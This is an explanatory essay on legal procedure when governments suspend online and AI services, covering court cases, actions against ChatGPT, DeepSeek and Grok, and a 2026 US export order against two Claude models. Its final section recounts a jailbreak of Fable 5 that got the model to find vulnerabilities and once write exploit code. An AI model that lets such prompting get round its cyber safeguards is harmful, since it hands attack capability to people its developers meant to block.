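In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court gave officials much more time. A grand jury had indicted the president of a small Iowa bank for making false statements to the agency that insured its deposits, and the agency suspended him. He asked for a hearing, and officials scheduled it for 19 days later. The law allowed them 30 days to hold the hearing and another 60 to decide. The justices unanimously accepted that even the full 90 days would usually be lawful.

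The justices reached the 90-day figure by weighing the harm from delay, the government's reason for it and the chance that the suspension was a mistake. The grand jury's indictment mattered most, because it meant that an independent body had already found probable cause to believe that the banker had committed a serious crime. The indictment had also already damaged his reputation, so the suspension added little further damage. The justices also thought that he had an interest in a slower decision, since officials who had to hurry might leave the suspension in place whenever they were unsure. The ruling does not give every agency 90 days, because an agency that acts on its own suspicions lacks the support of a grand jury's finding.

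### A three-week suspension without notice

Suppose an app translates spoken conversations for 8 million subscribers, who each pay $10 a month. A federal agency believes criminals can use a flaw in the app to download users' recordings. The agency orders the company to shut the app down, with no warning and no procedure for a hearing, and lifts the order three weeks later.

If the company refunds its customers for the lost time, the cost is roughly:

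8,000,000 × $10 × 21/30 = $56 million

The company will probably also lose some subscribers for good, and it generally can't recover lost profits from the federal government even if a judge later finds the order unlawful.

The risk of error is also high, because nobody outside the agency has checked its work and the company may already have fixed the flaw. An extra safeguard could take little effort, since an official could phone the company's security team an hour before signing the order. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court required schools to explain the evidence to a pupil facing a suspension of ten days or less and listen to the pupil's side. If the pupil is dangerous, the school can remove them first and have the conversation as soon as practicable. A federal agency should likewise be able to explain its evidence to a company with 8 million customers and listen to its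 response.

The government has a strong interest in stopping the theft of private conversations, and criminals could steal more of them during any legal delay. That probably justifies shutting the app down before a hearing if the agency had solid evidence of an immediate danger, but it doesn't justify making the company wait three weeks for the hearing. Like Barchi, the company would serve the entire suspension before officials had to prove anything. The agency would struggle to rely on *Mallen* because no independent body had looked at the evidence.

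Different facts could change the result.

| Changed fact | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The agency had known about the flaw for two months | It would struggle to explain why it could not give the company a day's notice |
| The company could get an answer within five days and then go to court | The order would resemble the mine closures in *Hodel* and would probably survive |
| A judge had reviewed the evidence and approved the order | The agency could defend a longer wait, as in *Mallen* |
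| The order only stopped the app from storing recordings | The company would lose much less, so a slower hearing might be acceptable |
| Officials objected to what the translations said | The First Amendment would require much stronger safeguards |

The last change matters because *Hodel* relied on an older ruling that a later hearing is enough "where only property rights are concerned", and closing a coal mine doesn't restrict speech. When officials suppress speech because of its content, they usually have to go to a judge quickly and justify it, a rule the Supreme Court imposed on Maryland's film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). An order about a security flaw in a translation app falls somewhere in between, since it isn't based on content but still stops millions of conversations.

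### What officials must reveal

A hearing is of little use to a company that doesn't know the evidence against it. In 2012 the Ralls Corporation, which had Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, near restricted military airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of officials that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, recommended blocking the deal, and that September President Obama ordered Ralls to give up the wind farms. Ralls had submitted arguments, met the officials and answered their questions, but nobody had told it what evidence they were relying on, so it could only guess which facts to dispute.

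The D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls Corp. v. Comm. on Foreign Inv. in the U.S.* (2014) that the government had violated due process by issuing an order against Ralls without first telling the company what it planned to do, showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it respond. The government could keep the classified evidence secret. The court applied this rule despite the government's substantial interest in national security, and without knowing whether a reply from Ralls would have changed the president's mind.

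The investment law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, just as the main export-control statute exempts many decisions from ordinary judicial review. The D.C. Circuit held that it could still review whether Ralls had received a fair procedure, though not whether the wind farms threatened national security. A company fighting a suspension under a similar law should therefore be able to challenge the procedure on constitutional grounds, even if it can't ask a judge to decide how dangerous its product is.

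The government also argued that Ralls had no property interest that due process protected, because it had bought the companies knowing that the president might undo the deal. The judges replied that officials can't escape due process by announcing in advance that they may take something. They said Ralls's rights differed from those that exist only under a government licence that officials can revoke at any time. A company that needs such a licence to serve foreign customers might have a weaker claim to those sales.

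Ralls won in court but did not get its wind farms back. The trial court told CFIUS to hand over the unclassified material, accept a written rebuttal and make a new recommendation to the president, according to the law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. Mondaq's *US government produces unclassified documents in litigation regarding CFIUS review* reports that the government produced documents but still required Ralls to sell. An explanation would probably be more valuable to a software company, which can patch a flaw once it knows about it, than it was to Ralls, which could not change the airspace around its wind farms.

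### Reasons that a court can test

European judges go further and check whether the government's reasons are true. In October 2001, at the request of the United States, a United Nations committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The EU then froze his assets without telling him why. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze because he had no way to challenge it. Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* explains that the court left the freeze in force for three months so that officials could correct the procedure.

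The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, let Kadi comment on it and kept him on the list. He sued again, and in 2013 the European Court of Justice ruled that officials in such cases must disclose at least the summary of reasons, hear the person's reply and examine carefully and impartially whether the accusations are well founded. They can impose an initial asset freeze without notice, so that the person can't move the money beforehand, but they must complete these steps before deciding to keep the freeze in place.

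The judges then checked each accusation against Kadi's reply and found no evidence for any of them, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013). The Commission had followed a much better procedure the second time, but it still lost because it had only the UN's summary and could not prove the allegations in it. The American court in *Ralls* would not have required that proof.

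This approach would suit suspensions of online services. Officials could act first if necessary, but would have to give reasons soon afterwards and defend them before renewing the order. India's review committees, which are made up of civil servants, are a weaker check.

### The case for delay and secrecy

Governments can have good reasons for keeping evidence secret. In Kadi's case, the EU institutions and the United Kingdom pointed out that other countries had supplied the evidence in confidence. If a court publishes an ally's intelligence, the ally may stop sharing it. Kadi replied that he could not disprove general allegations without seeing the evidence behind them. It is very hard for someone to prove that he has never helped al-Qaeda, but if he is accused of attending a meeting on a particular day, he may be able to prove that he was in hospital.

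One compromise is to show the evidence only to the judge. The American government does this in some disputes over the No Fly List, its list of people who may not board commercial flights, and refuses to show the evidence even to lawyers with security clearances. Prelogar (2024), then the solicitor general, told the Supreme Court that sharing it more widely would create further risks to national security. British courts can appoint a special advocate, a cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the person excluded from seeing it, but generally can't discuss it with that person. Even this limited help is worth having, because a judge who hears only the government's account will have trouble spotting an innocent explanation.

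Secrecy is harder to defend when the danger comes from a flaw in the company's own product. Publishing the flaw might help attackers, but hiding it from the company keeps the people best able to fix it from doing so. Officials could tell the company about the flaw while protecting whoever reported it.

A rushed hearing may produce a bad decision, especially when the evidence is complicated. In *Mallen*, the Supreme Court found this a persuasive reason for delay. But *Hodel* shows that officials can be both quick and careful by deciding within days whether to lift the order temporarily, then taking longer over the full case.

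### When the government withdraws the order

A three-week suspension may end before a court can decide even a fast lawsuit. The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only live disputes, so a judge will often dismiss a case as moot once the order has ended.

The weapons maker U.S. Ordnance sued the State Department over a policy of refusing its applications for export licences. It lost in the trial court and appealed. In April 2007, while the appeal was pending, the department wrote that it would end the policy within two weeks and consider each application individually. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007) because it saw no reasonable expectation that the department would repeat its actions. It also vacated the trial court's judgment, which no longer counted as a ruling against the company. U.S. Ordnance got its applications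 processed. But the next company to face such a policy would have to litigate again, because the court left open whether the ordinary law on judicial review could be used to challenge a refused arms-export licence.

The government does not always avoid review this way. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, was in Sudan when FBI agents told him he was on the No Fly List. He says they offered to help get him off it if he would inform on members of his mosque in Portland, Oregon. He refused, and later sued from Sweden. In 2016 the government took him off the list and asked the court to dismiss the case. An official later declared that Fikre would not be put back on the list "based on the currently available information". In its Supreme Court brief, *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Justice Department argued that this promise and his removal from the list were enough to end the dispute. Two appeals courts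 had accepted similar promises in other cases, as the Supreme Court noted when it agreed to hear Fikre's.

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Fikre. When a defendant stops doing something because of a lawsuit, the case is moot only if the defendant can show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to happen again. Otherwise, a defendant could stop, have the case dismissed and then resume, as Howe (2024) explains in *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward*. The government's promise covered what Fikre had already done, but not what would happen if he did something similar in future.

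To prove that a case is moot, the government doesn't have to admit that it was wrong. National Review quotes a separate opinion in which Justice Samuel Alito stressed that the government need not disclose classified information either. A judge could then have to assess the government's promise about its future conduct without knowing why officials acted.

After *Fikre*, a letter that lifts a suspension "in light of current information" should not be enough to end a lawsuit, though one that permanently abandons the legal theory behind the order might be. The later ruling might have helped U.S. Ordnance, but the company had agreed that the department's letter resolved its immediate problem. Companies usually sue to get back to business, and once they have, they may see little point in paying lawyers to establish a principle.

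A separate exception lets courts hear challenges to government actions that ended too soon to be reviewed in time but could happen again. Before the president acted against Ralls, CFIUS had issued a temporary order that lasted 57 days. The D.C. Circuit allowed Ralls to challenge that order too, noting that courts generally consider less than two years too short for a case to be litigated through the Supreme Court. Ralls also had to show some likelihood of facing the same treatment again, and its plans to buy more wind farms were enough. A software company that releases a new product every few months could make the same argument about its next release.

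European courts are more willing to continue a case after the government withdraws its order. The UN and the EU both removed Kadi from their sanctions lists in 2012, months before his final court victory. In a similar case earlier in 2013, the European Court of Justice held that someone who has been removed from a sanctions list can still seek a ruling that the listing was unlawful, because the ruling may help restore their reputation. Such a ruling would be valuable to a company whose customers still remember the accusation after the order is withdrawn.

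### The provider or its users

The provider has the simplest route to court because it has lost contracts and revenue, the government caused the loss, and a judge can remedy it by lifting the order. But the provider may not want to sue an agency that can refuse its next licence or cancel its government contracts. Kaspersky withdrew from the American market without a court fight, and Tencent left it to WeChat's users to sue.

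Users have trouble bringing their own due process claims. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials decided to stop funding care at a nursing home, which meant that many elderly residents would have to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. Subscribers to a suspended app would face the same objection, however many of them there were.

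Users who challenge a suspension in court have a better chance when they complain about interference with their own communication, as the WeChat and TikTok users did in 2020. A person who only wants to read what others say needs a specific connection to the speaker, as the Supreme Court explained in *Murthy v. Missouri*. A paying subscriber probably has that connection, but someone who had planned to try the service next month probably doesn't.

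Users abroad have almost no chance of challenging an American order on constitutional grounds. In 2020 the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* that foreign citizens outside American territory do not have rights under the American constitution. If an American order shuts a service down worldwide, a customer in Brazil has to depend on the company or an American user to sue.

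*Trump v. CASA* (2025) generally limits federal judges to granting the relief that the plaintiffs themselves need. But if a service can't be restored for one user alone, as Judge Beetlestone found with TikTok, an injunction won by one user may have to restore it for everyone.

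## Regulators that have suspended AI services

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI had no hearing beforehand, and within a day it had closed ChatGPT to Italian users. Italy had no law on chatbots, but the Garante could act under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost any online service that handles people's data. Regulators in South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia have since suspended AI services under equally general laws. China and the EU now also have rules written for AI, under which regulators can stop a service.

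### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI confirmed that strangers might also have seen some paying subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their bank cards. The Garante learned of this from the press and opened an investigation.

The order the Garante issued ten days later was about other problems. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds. OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and it had no age check, although OpenAI's own terms excluded children under 13. All four problems had probably existed since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier, so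 it is hard to see why the Garante could not have given OpenAI a few days to respond.

Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a data protection authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". It doesn't mention suspending a service, but a chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI could hardly comply with such a ban and keep ChatGPT open in Italy. The company blocked Italian users and refunded subscribers. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, remained available. The block also didn't affect the data on Italians that OpenAI had already used in training, and the model continued to answer questions about them in other countries.

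The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone. The authority's rules allow this when a matter is too urgent to wait for a board meeting, but such an order is void from the start unless the board ratifies it within 30 days. Il Foglio (2023) called the decision the first of its kind and rather disruptive. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain how it would comply.

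OpenAI got a hearing sooner than that. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the company said on 3 April it was willing to meet, and its managers spoke to the board by video two days later. The board ratified the order on 8 April and on 11 April offered to suspend it if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of the month, with two more to follow. The table groups these conditions and gives OpenAI's replies, taken from the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

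| What the Garante required | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it uses personal data for training, and show users the explanation before they sign up | 30 April | Published a new policy and added links to it |
| Let people object to the use of their data for training | 30 April | Added online forms |
| Correct false information about people, or delete it if correction was technically impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form or email, and said it was still researching correction |
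| Stop relying on its contract with users to justify training | 30 April | Relied on its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Ask users' ages and keep out minors | 30 April | Barred under-13s, but let teenagers in if they stated that a parent had agreed |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed beforehand | 15 May | Gave a newspaper interview and bought advertisements without the Garante's agreement |
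| Plan a proper age check, and start using it | 31 May and 30 September | Chose the age-checking company Yoti |

On 28 April, OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and it restored ChatGPT in Italy the same day, four weeks after withdrawing it. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* notes that the new opt-out form was available across the EU, so the order also benefited people in other member states, who had not lost access to ChatGPT.

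The Garante's conditions were mostly notices, forms and a question about age, which a company can add in a few weeks. OpenAI didn't have to retrain the model. The complaint about false information was harder to fix, and the Garante let the service resume while OpenAI was still looking for a solution. That was probably sensible, because keeping ChatGPT closed until it stopped producing false information about people would have amounted to a permanent ban.

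### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT resumed service. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to report the March 2023 leak to the regulator, training models without first identifying a legal basis, giving people too little information, lacking age checks and not running the agreed media campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign.

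OpenAI appealed. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision a year later. The court based its judgment on which country's regulator had the power to decide (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had created an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had opened penalty proceedings.

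The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and that it had sent Ireland the file on the continuing ones. Judge Damiana Colla disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a change of establishment moves a case at any time before the final decision, so the Garante should have handed over everything in February 2024.

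Colla ruled only on competence. She did not consider whether OpenAI had broken privacy law or whether the 2023 suspension was lawful. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision.

The ruling nevertheless lets a company under investigation move its case to another country by opening a subsidiary there in time. Colla noted exceptions for purely local cases, for cases that the lead authority declines to handle and, under Article 66 of the GDPR, for urgent provisional measures. Urgent measures apply only in the authority's own country and last at most three months. The Garante could still suspend ChatGPT in an emergency, but for a longer suspension it would normally need the Irish regulator or the European Data Protection Board.

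### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had first halted a chatbot's data processing two months before the ChatGPT order. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika offers users a virtual friend or partner. It had no age check, and the Garante objected that it could give children sexual replies. In June the authority suspended that order too, subject to conditions. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025, partly because the age checks were still inadequate.

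DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, gained millions of downloads within days in January 2025 (Garante, 2026). The Garante asked the two companies behind it what data they collected, and they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. It did not have to defer to another regulator because DeepSeek had no recognised base in the EU. But it had little to negotiate with companies that denied its authority, and it does not appear to have lifted the order.

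South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission was gentler with the same app. It said that it "recommended" a temporary suspension and that DeepSeek "accepted" (Fortune, 2025). The commission said this was apparently the first time DeepSeek had suspended its service voluntarily (The Korea Times, 2025). The commission was investigating DeepSeek, so the company was not entirely free to refuse. Still, the commission announced the request publicly and later published its findings, which made this arrangement much easier to scrutinise than Apple's removal of ICEBlock.

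New downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app and the website stayed available, but the commission advised users of both not to enter personal information, according to The Asia Business Daily.

In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. According to a Reuters report on the site of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the data included what users typed, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine, a ByteDance group company. DeepSeek told the commission that it had blocked those transfers from 10 April. Because the suspension stopped only new downloads, existing users' prompts could have continued to reach Volcano Engine for almost eight weeks after it began.

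DeepSeek then revised its privacy policy, published a Korean version and accepted some of the commission's recommendations. Downloads resumed on 28 April, as The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports.

| Suspension | Who received the order | What existing users kept | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy, 2023 | Luka | Little, since Luka appears to have blocked access from Italy | Conditional suspension of the order after about five months, and a later fine |
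| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | OpenAI | No access from Italy, but refunds for subscribers | Return after four weeks, and a later fine that a court annulled |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Two Chinese companies | Reportedly the website and installed apps | No known lifting of the order |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | DeepSeek, through a recommendation | The website and installed apps | New downloads after ten weeks |

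The Garante's orders worked best against OpenAI, which wanted European customers and was willing to negotiate. The Garante's formal ban on DeepSeek seems to have achieved less than the Korean recommendation did.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to turn photographs of women and children into sexual images, often in public replies on X. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. They were the first countries to block it, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026).

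Indonesia and Malaysia relied on laws other than privacy law. RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* reports that Indonesia's communications ministry used a 2020 regulation covering private online services and summoned X to explain itself. Malaysia's communications regulator cited a 1998 law against obscene and other offensive content online.

Malaysia gave more warning than Italy had. The regulator said it sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards, and received replies on 7 and 9 January (Bernama, *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today*, 2026). It said the replies mainly described how users could report harmful images, which it found insufficient because the risk came from the design of the tool. This objection was reasonable, because other people have already seen a fake nude photograph by the time the woman it depicts reports it.

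The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said he had instructed the regulator to impose the restriction after receiving its report, and that it applied only to Grok, not to the rest of X (Bernama, 2026). People could therefore keep using X for other things. But Grok also works inside X, where internet providers can't easily block it separately, so the government still needed X's cooperation.

The Philippines also blocked Grok, from 16 to 21 January. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, calls the restrictions conditional and corrective because the authorities promised to restore access once the companies obeyed local law and improved their safeguards. The three governments differed in how much evidence they wanted.

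Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, two days after X confirmed at a meeting that it had put the safeguards in place. SoyaCincau (2026) reports that the regulator relied on X's explanations and "initial confirmations" and would continue to monitor the service. In the Philippines, an official said his agency had checked the safeguards and was satisfied, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026).

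Indonesia waited until 1 February but then accepted a written plan. Antara reports that X promised stronger technical protections, limits on some features and a procedure for responding to incidents. The ministry said it would test whether these worked and might block Grok again. None of the governments seems to have published a measurable standard, such as how often Grok must refuse a set of test requests. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the governments lifted their blocks because the safeguards were good enough or because they had already shown their disapproval.

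The three Asian blocks put pressure on X, which announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It is unclear how much the blocks contributed to this change, because regulators elsewhere were also pressing X. They included the European Commission, which opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act later that month without restricting access.

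### China's rule on AI companions

China's rule on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued it in April, according to Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026). It covers services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots and work assistants fall outside it unless they offer this kind of interaction. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) contrasts the rule with China's earlier and broader regulation of generative AI.

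The law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation of the rule. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to offer children under 14 any other companion service. They must identify users who are minors. They may not flatter users into emotional dependence or make replacing human contact a goal of the service. They must remind users about the time after two hours without a break. If a user seems about to commit suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

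A provider must also carry out a safety assessment and file it with the provincial authorities when it launches a service, and again if the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check for these assessments and can suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

Officials can order a service to stop, but normally only as a last step. Unless another law sets the penalty, they first issue a warning and set a deadline for correcting the violation, and they may suspend new registrations or related services in the meantime. They order the provider to stop if it refuses to correct the violation or if the case is serious. The fine is at most 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), or 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health was harmed.

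ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion apps even though the rule allows adults to have a virtual partner and no published order told the companies to withdraw. The text of the rule therefore does not support Stanciuc's (2026) claim, in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, that it "forced" them to. Officials may have pressed the companies in private, but the companies also had their own reasons. They could not easily prove which users were adults, and it is hard to tell a companion that people like from one they depend on. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its other products may not think one app is worth the risk.

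Who had decided made little difference to the users. Stanciuc describes Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Other users tried to rebuild their companions by uploading old chats to different services. The rule helps users a little by requiring providers to let them copy their chat records and, if possible, to announce closures in advance. It has no transition period for people already attached to a companion, although preventing harm from emotional dependence was one of its main purposes.

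### Withdrawal and recall under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI systems partly like toys or machinery, which national market surveillance authorities can remove from sale. It distinguishes a withdrawal, which stops further supply, from a recall, which can include "disabling the use" of a system that customers already have. For a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers, a recall would mean switching it off for European customers.

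Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must first evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its own country.

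The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If none of them objects, the measure counts as justified and the other states must take suitable action too. If any of them objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification whether to uphold the measure for the whole EU or require the authority to withdraw it. When the system involves a practice that the Act bans, such as harmful manipulation, the periods are 30 and 60 days.

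The company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts against it. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. The Garante followed much the same procedure with OpenAI in 2023.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, but their reach is limited for now because an authority generally has to find a breach of the Act, and many of the Act's duties are not yet in force. In 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the main requirements for "high-risk" systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 82 lets authorities act against a system that is dangerous despite complying with the Act, but only if it is high-risk. Until the postponed rules apply, an order would most likely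 be based on a banned practice or a failure to label AI-generated content. The legislators also agreed to ban AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent, which would give European authorities a clearer basis for acting if the Grok affair were repeated.

The Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 93 lets it request that a provider comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a "systemic risk" (large-scale harm from the most capable models), or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The clause on withdrawing a model omits that condition and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A company facing withdrawal would surely argue that the most drastic measure can't require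 less evidence than a milder one.

Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The provider has the same right to be heard as a company facing a national authority. But Article 93 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide and no expiry date for a restriction, so a model could stay off the market indefinitely unless the Commission lifted the restriction or the EU's courts intervened.

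Under Article 93 the Commission makes requests, but it can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 does not let the Commission order internet providers to block the model, so a company with no European business to protect might behave as DeepSeek did in Italy.

The Commission has also had these powers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act, so some older models are protected for now. Neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have used the Act to take an AI service off the market.

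## The June 2026 United States order against two Claude models

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. When American officials wanted to restrict two new AI models in June 2026, they used export controls, which mostly concern goods such as microchips and machine tools. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and the public could not use Fable 5 again for almost three weeks.

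Commerce withdrew the order before any court ruled on it, so it is still uncertain whether a foreigner who asks an American chatbot a question receives an "export".

### The launch, the letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to find and fix security flaws. A person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

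At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to have a licence to send either model abroad, transfer it within or between foreign countries, or release it to a foreign national inside the United States. Foreign nationals included anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, even if they worked for Anthropic. The requirement took effect immediately and would last until Commerce sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

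Suppose an American and a German on a student visa share a flat in Boston. Under the order, Anthropic could still serve the American but not the German. Their IP addresses would show that both were in Boston, but their email addresses and bank cards wouldn't show their nationalities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the two Claude models for all customers within hours. Its other models stayed available.

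Americans therefore lost a service they could lawfully use, as Adobe's Venezuelan customers nearly did in 2019. But Adobe had misread an order that did not cover most of those customers, while Anthropic was forbidden to serve a large share of its users and could not tell which ones, because checking passports would have taken far longer than an evening.

The shutdown also affected people the American government presumably wanted to have access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking officials to lift the restrictions.

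### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found one for Fable 5, and the White House learned of it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest public version of the government's case, which came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He presented the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

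Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, mentions no such request. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

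The two accounts of what happened before the letter may conflict less than they seem to. Reuters' source said the administration contacted Anthropic on Friday, the day of the letter. If that was the first contact, the company had at most a few hours to study the report. Its engineers would have thought an answer such as "we don't think this is serious" was reasonable, but White House officials could easily have taken it as a refusal.

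On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 had, in one case, also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a fact missing from its first statement. It said it had then given the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but a false claim would have been risky because Amazon and the government both had the original report and could repeat the test. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop anyone from doing what the report described.

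A better argument available to officials was that a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards might be the first sign of a larger one. Fable 5 is essentially Mythos 5 behind safeguards, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Someone who got past every safeguard would have that ability. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak got only as far as that margin. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

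The government's later conduct fits Anthropic's account better. Officials lifted the order after the company trained a filter against this one technique. They probably would have required more if they had believed that the safeguards as a whole had failed.

Lutnick's letter also gave a different reason from the one stated publicly. It cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, whom the order left free to use Fable 5. Export law can do little about him, so the government's choice to use that law seems to have determined which users it restricted.

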